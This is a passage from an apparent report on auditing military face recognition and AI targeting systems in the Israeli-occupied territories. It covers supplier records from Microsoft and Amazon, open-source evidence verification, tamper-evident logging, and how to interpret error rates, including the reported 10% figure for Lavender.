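With full access, an auditor can trace one refusal at Mara's turnstile from the camera image through the template, score and threshold to the soldier who looked at the screen. Only full access can reliably show why the software produced a particular result, so it suits duties that depend on inputs and settings, such as the ban on adverse distinction in Article 27. It also provides most of the numbers for a necessity test.

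But the army still controls what the auditors see, and it could show them a cleaned-up version of the program that runs at the checkpoint. Auditors can detect this with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file and that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. If the auditors pick a turnstile that morning, and the hashes of its program and settings match those of the copies they examined, the files are the same. The settings are included because the threshold may be stored there. The army might also offer easy cases or rehearse its staff, so the auditors should draw the sample themselves and ask each operator about particular entries in the log.

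Even complete logs record only what happens inside the system. They might show that a turnstile stayed shut for forty seconds, but not that a soldier told a resident to name her brother's employer or go home. They also omit residents who have stopped using the road. To assess coercion under Article 31 and civil life under Article 43, an auditor who has every file still has to talk to people.

### What a supplier's records can prove

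Contracts show what the army bought, and sometimes why. Invoices show how much of it the army used and when, and configuration records show which services it switched on. Support tickets are often the most revealing, because the army's own staff explain in them what they are trying to do. These records usually date from before any dispute, so the company had little reason to slant them.

These records are easy to misread, though. An army may pay for storage it never fills, or one unit may hold the account while another uses it. "Image analysis" on an invoice could mean counting lorries or searching for faces. A company with something to hide could also release only the records that help it.

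Supplier records are most useful for checking compliance with duties that depend on scale and dates. They can show whether a programme started before the army published any rule for it, and whether the stored data shrank when a retention period ended. They contain almost nothing about how soldiers treated individuals.

### Microsoft's reviews of its Israeli military contracts

Microsoft (2025) reported in May 2025 that its first review had found no evidence that its Azure cloud or its AI had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft also acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does in a government cloud that other companies supply. With those gaps, the reviewers could hardly have found most of the uses they were looking for,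 so an auditor would have recorded the result as "undetermined".

In August the Guardian and its partners reported on the stored telephone calls, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Smith (2025), the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. The reviewers never opened the ministry's files, but the records they examined supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, and Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

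Both reviews drew on Microsoft's own staff and documents but reached different results, probably because the second set of reviewers knew what to look for. Microsoft said in August that the report had raised "additional and precise allegations", and Smith later thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. An outside auditor who approaches a supplier should therefore give it account names, dates and data centres where possible, and not just ask whether anyone has misused the product.

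According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the country's data protection regulator internal screenshots from whistleblowers. The council says they show that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once, which let the ministry transfer huge surveillance files from Europe to Israel. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, the day after the Guardian's report, before Microsoft opened its second review on 15 August. Microsoft replied that the customer chose to move its own data and that this "in no way impeded our investigation".

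Microsoft could be right about that, because its reviewers were never going to open the files. The move matters more for the regulator, which might have been able to force someone to open the files while they were in the European Union. In December 2025 the regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the inquiry ended on 4 June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the factual findings unchanged. In it, the company promised stricter checks before national security contracts, regular policy reviews, more guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It also promised to re-examine how it oversees employees who hold foreign security clearances.

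The promise about clearances probably responds to earlier concerns about Microsoft's Israeli office. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported in May that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an internal investigation. The investigation considered whether the Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. According to the Guardian, it also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between the company and the army. Microsoft's summary mentions neither matter. If local staff with clearances knew things they could not tell their managers, a sincere denial from headquarters could still be wrong. An auditor should ask who in the company was cleared to know, and treat anyone else's statement as covering only what that person could see.

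Rights groups wanted Microsoft to publish more. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* criticized the company for not disclosing which services it had suspended and which remained active. EFF, an American digital rights group, dates the letter to 7 May 2026. The June summary doesn't name the services either.

An auditor could still answer several questions from Microsoft's records without listening to any calls. The monthly storage figures are the most promising. With calls averaging two minutes, a month's recordings would take up about 1,400 terabytes. If Unit 8200 deleted calls after a month, its storage would have risen for about a month and then levelled off at around that figure. If it kept everything, its storage would have grown by about 1,400 terabytes every month and passed 11,000 terabytes within nine months. The billing records would show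 which of these happened, though the auditor would first have to separate the unit's storage from the rest of the ministry's.

Other records could provide evidence about other duties. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* includes the Guardian's claim that the unit had a "customised and segregated area" within Azure. Engineers would have needed some description of its purpose to build one. Microsoft says its chief executive did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store, and the design documents would show whether the engineers did. The Irish complaint also alleges that Azure hosts critical parts of Al Minasseq. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* (2025), the council calls Al Minasseq central to Israel's control of Palestinians'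 movement. A list of the ministry's accounts and the applications on them could confirm or refute the hosting allegation. Microsoft also says it invited the ministry to show that its use of the disabled services was within the rules. If the ministry answered, its reply would be a rare explanation from the user of what it used the services for.

### What Amazon could know without looking

In November 2026, after the report about the 3.5 million photographs, a spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business said the company had no "visibility" into the workloads that customers run, according to The Jerusalem Post. The spokesperson also denied that Israeli soldiers had worked from Amazon's offices in Tel Aviv and described visits there as routine.

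The statement about workloads is probably true in the sense that Amazon's staff don't look at customers' photographs, but Amazon could still have known what the photographs were for. *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) cites leaked documents in which the army told Amazon the purpose of the upload. If that message exists, somebody at Amazon received it and the company has a copy. Quds News Network, a partisan Palestinian outlet, summarises a separate report by The Intercept on Amazon's internal documents. According to the summary, the ministry received access to Rekognition for an intelligence project under the army's Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank. An auditor should check The Intercept's documents before relying on the summary.

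Amazon also charges by use. Rekognition has separate operations for adding faces to a collection and searching it, and the price depends on the number of images processed and faces stored. If the usage records showed 3.5 million images processed in February 2024, no searches afterwards, and an empty collection by April, that would look like an abandoned trial. Forty thousand searches a month for two years would look like a working tool, and would settle a question that the Guardian's report left open. A record of no searches would not rule out that the army matched the faces, because it could have copied the photographs to its own computers and used other software there.

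Getting those records would be harder than in Microsoft's case. The photographs reportedly went to a data centre near Tel Aviv, and The Decoder notes that Amazon and Google built Israeli data centres under a government contract called Project Nimbus to keep state data away from foreign regulators. Under leaked contract terms quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the companies may not suspend the government's access and must warn Israel, through signals hidden in payments, when they have given its data to a foreign court or investigator. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. A lawyer seeking Amazon's records abroad should still assume that the army will hear about it, and ask the court to order the company to preserve the records before asking for copies.

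### Evidence from outside

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can be faked or misread | Duties it reaches best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked documents | Stated purposes, orders, names of data fields | Forgery; a draft that nobody carried out; a selection that leaves out the context | Collective penalties, adverse distinction, legal basis |
| Testimony | What soldiers did and asked, and what happened to people who refused | Faulty memory, invention, one unit's habits taken for policy | Coercion, respect for the person, collective penalties |
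| Photographs of equipment | That a device stood in a certain place on a certain date | A dead or dummy camera; a maker's logo that reveals nothing about the software | Notice to residents, unequal treatment of groups |
| Network measurements | The route of internet traffic and the dates it changed | A repair or cable fault; interception that was possible but never happened | Civil life, privacy |
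| Satellite images | Barriers, queues, demolished buildings and roughly when they appeared | Gaps between images, cloud, mislabelled dates; no sign of the reason | Destruction of property, forcible transfer, free movement |
| Procurement records | What officials planned to buy, for how much and with what features | A cancelled purchase; vague wording; secret contracts that never appear | Necessity, legal basis |

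Each kind of evidence has gaps that another can fill, and the better investigations use several at once. Amnesty International (2023) describes doing this for its report on face recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem. Its researchers interviewed Palestinian residents during fieldwork in 2022, analysed open-source material, and then used testimony that Breaking the Silence had collected from soldiers to corroborate their findings. *‘The system learns to recognize you’* (Kawash, 2023), an interview with the research team, adds that the researchers spoke to activists, students and local experts.

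Residents and soldiers stood on opposite sides of the same turnstile and had no obvious way to coordinate their accounts. Their accounts are therefore strong evidence where they match, such as on whether a system existed and roughly how it worked, even though no outsider examined the software. An auditor needs the system's log to resolve conflicts between the accounts, such as over how people the system did not recognise were treated.

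Amnesty's researchers learned less from hardware. According to The Times of Israel, they linked two companies, Hikvision and TKH Security, to cameras in East Jerusalem, but could not definitively name the companies behind Red Wolf. A passer-by can photograph a camera, but the software that receives its images may run in another city. Logos on a slide are similarly limited as evidence. Responsible Statecraft describes the army's computing commander showing the Amazon and Google logos at her 2024 conference talk. This is good evidence that the army used the companies' clouds, but very little evidence of what it used them for.

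Mapping requires less cooperation. *Barriers and Roadblocks in the Mt Hebron Regional Council*, by Kerem Navot, an Israeli group that studies land policy in the West Bank, maps every checkpoint and roadblock in the Mount Hebron area. Settlers are only 2.5% of the population there, and the map is intended to show how the barriers restrict everyone else. Such a map can establish which roads an army has closed and to whom, but not what a soldier's screen displayed at any of them.

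The London research agency Forensic Architecture, which identified the camera checkpoints in Gaza, relies heavily on residents' videos and photographs, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Forensic Architecture lists geolocation, shadow analysis, synchronisation and remote sensing among its methods. To map a checkpoint, an investigator matches fixed objects in a video, such as a water tower or a road junction, with a satellite image. Satellite images from before and after show roughly when the barrier went up. An investigator can also line up two videos of the same event using a sound that both recorded, such as a gunshot.

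### Authenticating a video under the Berkeley Protocol

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, published in 2020 by the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, was the first common standard for such investigations. It does not bind courts, but it gives auditors a procedure whose steps a judge can follow.

Suppose a stranger posts a video of soldiers turning villagers back at Mara's turnstile, with a caption dating it to 12 March. The investigators first quickly assess whether the video is relevant, probably genuine and safe to collect. They then capture the web address, the page and its code, the video file with any embedded data, and the surrounding comments, and record the time of collection and the collector's name. They hash the file immediately and keep an untouched original, so anyone can later check that the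 copy in court matches it. They also log everyone who handles it afterwards.

Investigators verify the source, the file and the content separately. For the source, they ask whether the account belongs to someone who could have been there and whether an older copy exists elsewhere. For the file, they look for signs of editing and check whether the embedded time matches the caption. Both file checks can mislead, since social media sites usually strip embedded data and anyone can change a phone's clock.

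The video's content is harder to fake consistently. A three-metre post in the video casts a four-metre shadow on level ground, so the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon (the angle whose tangent is 3/4). At a known place on 12 March, the sun reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. If the caption gives noon and the shadow gives nine o'clock, something is wrong. The calculation can't confirm the year, and other dates would give similar shadows, so the investigators would also compare the weather and any building work in the background.

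Anyone can now use AI to make a convincing video of a checkpoint, so a second video from another angle, or a witness whom investigators reach independently, is stronger evidence than a lack of visible editing.

### What a lawful system should record

Much of this work is necessary only because armies don't keep the right logs or won't share them. A usable log can be simple, but for each search it should record at least the following.

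| Record | Example | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Operator 4471, checkpoint unit | Whether this person had authority to search |
| When and for what purpose | 3 March, 06:41, identity check | Whether the purpose falls within the published order |
| What went in | Image reference and its hash, camera 2 | Whether the image was usable |
| What the system returned | Score of 0.78 against the card's template | Whether the operator saw a strong match or a marginal one |
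| Threshold and versions | 0.80; software 5.2; watchlist of 2 March | Whether the same search gives the same result again |
| Decision | Refused passage, 06:42, operator 4471 | Whether a person decided, and what followed |
| Reason | Face not matched; soldier did not check card by hand | Whether the stated ground was lawful |
| Deletion date | Image due for deletion 10 March; deleted 10 March | Whether the army keeps data longer than it needs |

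A search log alone would miss the most important changes, so the system should also record every change to the threshold, every addition to the watchlist and every export of data. The European Union's AI Act already requires civilian remote biometric identification systems to log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. An army that buys civilian software built for the European market may therefore already have most of these logging functions.

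A log of every crossing is a register of people's movements. If the army deletes Mara's photograph after a week but the log shows for ten years that she crossed at 06:41, deleting the photograph does little to protect her. The log should therefore identify her by a random number, and the army should keep the link to her name in a separate file that it deletes on schedule. Hashing her identity number instead would not protect her, because a computer can hash all one billion nine-digit numbers in seconds and find the one that matches.

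Auditors also need to know that nobody has rewritten the log. A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before, so that changing an old entry changes everything after it. A toy version shows how. Take three searches with thresholds of 80, 70 and 80. For each entry, multiply the previous check number by 7, add the threshold and keep the remainder after dividing by 97, starting from zero:

80 → 80

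(7 × 80) + 70 = 630 → 48

(7 × 48) + 80 = 416 → 28

The last check number in the log is 28. Suppose an officer later changes the 70 to 80 to hide that somebody lowered the threshold for the second search. The second check number becomes 58 and the last becomes 1, so anyone who noted down the 28 will see that the log has changed. A real system hashes the whole entry together with the previous hash, using a function such as SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a false entry that gives the same hash.

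The officer could recalculate every later hash so that the altered log looked consistent. To prevent this, the army has to deposit the latest hash every night with somebody outside its control, perhaps a court registry. The hash reveals nothing about the searches. If the army arranges the hashes in a tree, it can also disclose one entry without the others. In a log of a million searches, it would need about twenty additional hashes to prove that Mara's entry was in the log on the night of the deposit.

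The technique cannot ensure that entries are true or complete. An operator who types "suspicious behaviour" for every refusal produces a secure but uninformative record, and a soldier who turns people back without using the system leaves no entry. Evidence from outside the system helps auditors check the log. If residents kept dated notes of thirty refusals in March and the log contains only twenty-six of them, the auditors can ask about the other four.

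### Protecting residents and sources

Those notes could also get people into trouble. The army holds the crossing records and the register of residents, so leaving out names protects people much less than it would in an ordinary survey. Suppose 20,000 people a day use Mara's checkpoint over sixteen hours and the turnstile refuses 2% of them. That is 400 refusals a day, or about one every two and a half minutes. An audit that reports "a nurse, refused at 06:41 on 3 March" effectively names her. Giving only the hour would leave about 25 refusals that could be hers, and giving only the week would leave 2,800, though "nurse" may still narrow them to one. Auditors should test each published example against what the army already knows, and change or drop any detail that the finding doesn't need.

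Witnesses' fear already limits the evidence. When Forensic Architecture investigated the killing of a young Palestinian man at a West Bank checkpoint, it found witnesses who had filmed the aftermath but were at first afraid of being identified, according to GIJN.

In *Victim/survivor-centeredness, data protection and open-source collection in accountability*, Ghuma and Reta (2024) draw on their work for the UN body that preserves evidence of crimes in Syria. They argue that investigators should decide in advance why they are collecting material and for how long, and take no more than that purpose requires. Informed consent is essential for interviews, but it isn't enough. Someone who uploads a video may not have expected a prosecutor to watch it, and the people in it had no say. Investigators have a duty to reduce the risks to them whether or not anyone consented. Ghuma and Reta also recommend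 sharing material selectively with prosecutors. An auditor would do well to ask for a witness's consent again before passing on an interview given for a different purpose.

An auditor's archive is also at risk of seizure. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group in Ramallah, set up an investigation unit with Forensic Architecture in 2020. Israel designated Al-Haq a terrorist organisation in 2021, a designation the group rejects, and soldiers raided its offices in 2022. *They Are Shooting at Our Shadows*, an account of the unit's work, says that Israel now treats Palestinian rights groups as criminal. Researchers in such conditions should store names apart from testimony and keep an encrypted copy of the archive abroad. They should not carry interviews through checkpoints where soldiers search phones.

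A leaked document can reveal who leaked it, because the file may carry hidden marks that show who opened it, or because only a few people received it. Auditors can describe such a document without reproducing it, and have a second expert inspect the original in private. Going to a regulator may protect a source better than publishing. The whistleblowers in the Irish case, for example, are willing to answer the regulator's questions directly.

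### When the state claims secrecy

An army has good reasons to hide some of what an audit needs. Publishing a watchlist would warn the people on it, and someone who knows which cameras fail in the rain can plan around them. But telling residents that the army deletes their photographs after seven days, or reporting how many people it wrongly stopped last year, would not help an attacker. An auditor should ask the army to justify secrecy for each item and record any blanket refusal.

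The obvious way to audit material that really is sensitive is to use an auditor with a security clearance. Britain has a similar arrangement. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge whose staff inspect the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance and publish annual figures, including on errors. Israel's State Comptroller audits the army and can leave secret passages out of its public reports. Neither was set up to test whether an occupation complies with the Geneva Conventions, but their work suggests that inspectors can read secret files and still publish useful numbers.

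The weakness of using a cleared auditor is that the state grants the clearance and can withdraw it. An auditor who finds a breach may go to prison for describing it. The army and the auditor should therefore agree on written terms before the work starts. The army may black out methods and names, but not the finding on each duty, and the auditor may publish the number of pages blacked out and state any disagreement over them. If the army won't accept those terms, an uncleared auditor can write the test and choose the sample, and army technicians can run it under observation and release only the totals. This protects the data, but the auditor has to trust the technicians unless hashes deposited earlier show that the records haven't been changed.

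Courts have dealt before with states that refused to hand over evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain withheld naval orders from the International Court of Justice as secret, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. But they also held that when one state has exclusive control of the territory, the other may rely more freely on inferences from the known facts, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The European Court of Human Rights was firmer in *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013). It found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate by withholding a classified decision, partly because Russian courts had never seriously examined whether the secrecy was justified.

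An auditor who is denied access can apply the same reasoning. If an army has sole control of the logs, rejects inspectors with security clearance and won't even deposit a hash of the logs, its assurances about their contents deserve very little weight against consistent evidence from outside the system.

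## Measuring how often a system is wrong

Auditors who have a system's logs, or permission to run trials on it, can calculate how often it is wrong. The error rate depends on which errors they count and what total they divide by. A company can truthfully advertise that its software classifies 99.5% of passers-by correctly, even if nearly all the alerts it sends soldiers are wrong.

### False matches, misses and precision

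The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software labels a match. Auditors measure it by comparing many pairs of photographs of different people and counting the scores that reach the threshold. The miss rate is the share of searches for people on the watchlist that fail to find them. To measure it, auditors need new photographs of people they know are on the list.

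Both rates describe the software at a given threshold. Precision is the share of the people a system flags who belong to the category it is supposed to detect. If soldiers stop 100 people because of alerts and 30 of them are wanted, the precision is 30%. Precision also depends on who is in the crowd. The same software at the same threshold will have a lower precision on a street where hardly anyone is wanted, because fewer of its alerts will be correct.

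### From one comparison to a whole watchlist

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and the watchlist has N people on it. When someone who is not on the list walks past, the software has to get all N comparisons right. It gets each one right with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent of one another, it gets all of them right with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match, and so of a false alert, is therefore:

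P(false alert) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is much smaller than 1, a stranger's chance of triggering a false alert is very close to N × f, so doubling the watchlist roughly doubles the false alerts. If f is one in a million, a list of 500 people produces a false alert for about 1 stranger in 2,000, while a register of 2 million people produces one for about 86% of strangers. An army that searches a whole population register therefore needs a far lower false match rate than one that searches a short list to keep false alerts equally rare.

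The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, derives the same formula in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. NIST warns that the formula fits only software that searches by making N separate comparisons. Most products do this, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the false alert rate roughly constant as the list grows. For these products, auditors have to run trial searches.

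### An invented checkpoint

In an invented example, 10,000 people cross a checkpoint outside Mara's town each day. Two of them are wanted, and the watchlist has 5,000 names. The army can run the software at either of two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate per comparison | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Chance of a false alert for each unlisted person | 0.5% | 0.005% |
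| False alerts a day | about 50 | about 0.5 |
| Share of wanted people detected | 90% | 80% |
| Wanted people detected a day | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Precision | about 3.5% | about 76% |

The expected number of false alerts is the chance that a person who is not wanted triggers an alert, multiplied by the 9,998 such people. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by all alerts, which is 1.8 / 51.8 at the lower threshold and 1.6 / 2.1 at the higher one.

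At the lower threshold, the software correctly handles about 99.5% of the people who cross, yet more than 96% of the people it flags are not wanted. If 20 wanted people crossed each day instead of two, precision would rise to about 26% with no change to the software. An auditor should therefore not accept a precision figure from one checkpoint as evidence about another.

### What the threshold means for necessity

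Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 0.2 more wanted people a day, or one every five days, and causes about 49.5 more false alerts a day. The army therefore wrongly flags nearly 250 more people for each additional wanted person it detects.

Whether that trade is proportionate depends largely on what happens after an alert. If a soldier spends 30 seconds comparing a face with a card, 250 false alerts take up about two hours of residents' time in total. If soldiers hold each person overnight, residents spend a total of 250 nights in detention. The army could defend the first much more easily, particularly if the additional person caught was planning an attack.

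The army might be able to keep the lower threshold and add a second check, such as a fingerprint. Zwanenburg notes that combining several physical traits is likely to make a system more accurate but also more intrusive, because the army has to collect more data about everyone. If soldiers could resolve most alerts by looking at an identity card, it would be hard to argue that a fingerprint database is necessary.

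An auditor should also check whether the software uses a similarity threshold. NIST describes an investigative mode that returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photograph isn't in the database, every candidate returned is wrong. This may be tolerable for detectives who have time to eliminate candidates, but at a checkpoint it would produce a false alert for everyone not in the database.

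### What laboratory tests show

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it ranked first in most of the identification tests in NIST's newest results, including a search against 12 million people. It also reported that its errors in matching visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% from its 2025 submission. These are the company's own claims, and it gives no absolute error rates. A 40% reduction could mean that misses fell from 5% to 3%, or from 0.5% to 0.3%.

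Older figures give a better idea of the scale. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% while raising false alerts in 1 search in 1,000. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reports that NIST ranks products at a threshold that allows false alerts in 3 searches in 1,000. If a product achieves that rate by comparing each photograph separately with 12 million faces, it makes about one false match in 4 billion comparisons. The higher threshold in the invented example is therefore well within the reach of the best software, given good photographs.

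Not every army buys the most accurate system. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes a product whose best ranking was 112th among more than 350 algorithms. It missed 1.08% of true matches between border photographs at a false match rate of one in a million. With that miss rate, a turnstile that compares each resident with one stored template would wrongly refuse about 108 of every 10,000 crossings. NIST describes a missed match in access control as an inconvenience, which is fair for an office door, but at a military checkpoint it could keep someone from reaching a hospital.

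Auditors need to know which product and version the army runs. Truzman points out that the reported misidentifications in Gaza involved software from Corsight, not Amazon's Rekognition, so they are not evidence about Rekognition's error rate. An auditor could look up NIST's test results for a Corsight algorithm, but the army may have used a different version or threshold.

### Differences by sex, age and origin

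NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that most leading algorithms still have different error rates for different demographic groups. False matches are generally more common among women, Asian and African people, the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions. NIST groups people mainly by country or region of birth because it has no data on ethnicity or skin colour.

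Face recognition error rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. In one identification test, an algorithm raised false alerts in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Part of this difference arose because the database held about 94,000 East Asian women and 17,000 East European men, so each woman was compared with about 5.5 times as many people from her own group. After correcting for this, the women's false match rate per comparison was still about 15 times as high. The gap can be even larger when the groups also differ in age. Another algorithm, which compares one pair of faces at a time, wrongly matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons and Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

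The number of false alerts also depends on the algorithm. NIST compared algorithms at thresholds that gave East European women a false match rate of about 1 in 16 million. At those thresholds, the rate for West African women was about 4 times higher with one algorithm and about 60 times higher with another. If everyone at the invented checkpoint and on its watchlist were an East European woman, the formula would give about 3 false alerts a day. If they were all West African women, it would give about 13 a day with the first algorithm and nearly 190 with the second.

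None of this measures errors among Palestinians. That would require a trial on local faces. NIST's identification test covers people from East and South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. The closest published figure is probably for Iraqi men aged 20 to 35. One algorithm confused them with one another about once in 6,000 comparisons, compared with once in 24,000 for Polish men.

The make-up of a military database also tends to increase errors. NIST found that false matches between people of different sex or region of birth were generally at least ten times rarer than false matches within a group. A company that tests its software on random pairs from around the world will therefore report a low average false match rate. The databases behind the military cameras in Hebron reportedly hold only Palestinians, so the software there must distinguish between people who look much more alike, including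 brothers and cousins.

Auditors can summarise unequal error rates by dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, a measure that NIST uses. Suppose four groups have false match rates of 1, 1, 2 and 8 per million. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 2 × 8, which is 2, so the worst group's rate is four times the mean. This ratio would be good evidence for a finding on adverse distinction under Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, but the auditor should also report the four rates, because a system with the same high error rate for every group would have a perfect score of 1.

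NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false alerts in the group where they are most frequent. The higher threshold causes more misses in every group. Setting a different threshold for each group might avoid this, but the software would first have to classify people by sex or ethnicity, which raises a separate problem under Article 27.

### Police systems in the street

Tests of police cameras come closer to conditions at a checkpoint. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the live face recognition used by police in London and South Wales. It put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and had the volunteers walk past the cameras among ordinary pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.6, the software detected 89% of the volunteers. With a watchlist of 10,000, it raised a false alert for about 1 passer-by in 6,000.

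At the hypothetical checkpoint, with half as many names on the list, that performance would mean about 0.8 false alerts a day and a precision of roughly 68%. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the software raised more false alerts for Black people. One police force could therefore discriminate while another, using the same software at a higher threshold, did not.

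London's Metropolitan Police reported that it scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. It received 2,077 alerts and judged ten false, a precision of about 99.5%. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten errors are too few to establish a bias without knowing who walked past the cameras, but they are a good reason to check. The figures also leave out wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knew they were there.

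The laboratory got much worse results when it tested a tool that British police use to search custody photographs. At the threshold then in use, the tool returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold in response, then reversed this after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

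That reversal is a useful example for auditors of what to look for in an army's records. Having fewer leads does hamper investigators, but the number of leads is a poor measure of a tool's value if many of them are wrong. The police would have had a stronger case if they had counted how many of the lost leads identified the right person.

### Why the field differs from the laboratory

In the Lieber Institute article, Andersin notes that poor lighting, movement and awkward angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely with photographs from the field. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to photography. Cameras can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height sees very tall and very short people at an angle. A fixed camera at a turnstile would probably fail more often on children and wheelchair users for the same reason. The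 stored photograph may also be many years old.

Some researchers have criticised NIST for testing on images that are too clean. NIST accepts that it does not have images with every kind of fault, but replies that large differences in false matches between demographic groups appear even with excellent portraits, because developers have not trained their algorithms on diverse enough faces or to equalise these errors. It adds that poor images raise the miss rate but may raise or lower the differences in false matches, depending on the algorithm. An auditor therefore should not assume that better cameras would fix a discriminatory system, or that a laboratory result is the best case for every kind of error.

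A trial from the year an army installs a system may also become out of date. Zwanenburg describes "drift", in which the data a system receives slowly diverge from the data its developers trained it on. At a checkpoint this could happen as residents age, wear masks during an epidemic, or cover their faces in winter.

Auditors can test for false alerts without stopping anyone by running the installed system offline on a large batch of images, as NIST suggests. Suppose they search 60,000 photographs of people known not to be on the list against its 5,000 entries, making 300 million comparisons. If they find no false match, they can use a standard rule to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below three divided by the number of comparisons, or 1 in 100 million. The same 5,000 faces recur in each search, so the comparisons are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is somewhat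 greater.

Testers need volunteers to measure how often the system misses people, as in the London test. If the software detects 180 of 200 volunteers, its detection rate is very probably between 86% and 94%. But volunteers who have just been photographed are easier to recognise than a man whose only photograph is ten years old, so the testers should use reference photographs like the ones the army holds.

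### The reported 10 per cent for Lavender

Abraham's sources said that staff checked several hundred people whom Lavender had marked as militants and found that it was right about 90% of the time. Commentators often call the remaining 10% an "error rate", a term that could mean several things.

The sources' 10% figure must be the share of marked people whom the system marked wrongly, which is 3,700 of 37,000 and means a precision of about 90%. It can't be a share of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million civilians, because that would be 220,000 people, nearly six times as many as the system marked. It can't be a miss rate either, because the staff looked only at people the system had marked and could not have found the militants it overlooked.

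The same 3,700 people are about 0.17% of the civilian population, so a spokesperson could truthfully claim that the system correctly left 99.8% of civilians alone. But one in ten people on the list did not belong there, and that is the relevant figure for the duty to verify targets because it describes the people whom officers were considering attacking.

The sample adds some uncertainty. Its exact size is not public, so suppose that it contained 400 people and that the staff judged 40 of them wrong. With p as the share found wrong and n as the sample size, the usual 95% margin is:

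1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 0.029

The true share would then probably lie between 7% and 13%, or between about 2,600 and 4,800 of the 37,000 people. This margin accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for staff drawing it from the wrong list or judging it by the wrong standard.

The date of the sample could matter more than its size. If officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, as the officer B. told Abraham, each reduction would have added names that were more likely to be wrong, because people with lower scores are generally less likely to be militants. As a hypothetical example, if the check covered 30,000 people and found 10% wrongly listed, and officers later added 7,000 people, half of them wrongly, the list would contain 6,500 errors among 37,000 people, or nearly 18%. Staff could still quote the original 10%.

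Errors made after the system marks people add to the errors in marking them. If 90% of marked people were militants, and 90% of marked people still had their own telephones, the army would be tracking a militant in only about 81% of cases, assuming the two problems were unrelated. An auditor should therefore measure errors among the people the army attacked as well as among those on the list.

### Who decides that a flagged person was a civilian

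When face recognition misidentifies a woman at a checkpoint, soldiers can usually find the mistake by checking her identity card or fingerprints. Auditors call such an independent answer "ground truth". No comparable record exists of who belongs to an armed group, because the group does not publish its membership list and the army's list may be what the auditors are testing.

Abraham does not say what evidence the staff used to judge the sample. If they consulted the same intercepted calls and contacts that had produced the scores, they were partly checking the system against its own data. Suppose they reviewed 400 people. For 300 they found separate evidence of membership, such as a captured payroll. For 60 they found only the telephone contacts that the software had already used, and for 40 they found evidence that the person was a civilian. Staff who counted the 60 as correct would report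 that the system was right about 90% of the sample. An auditor would report that independent evidence confirmed 75%, contradicted 10%, and left 15% unresolved.

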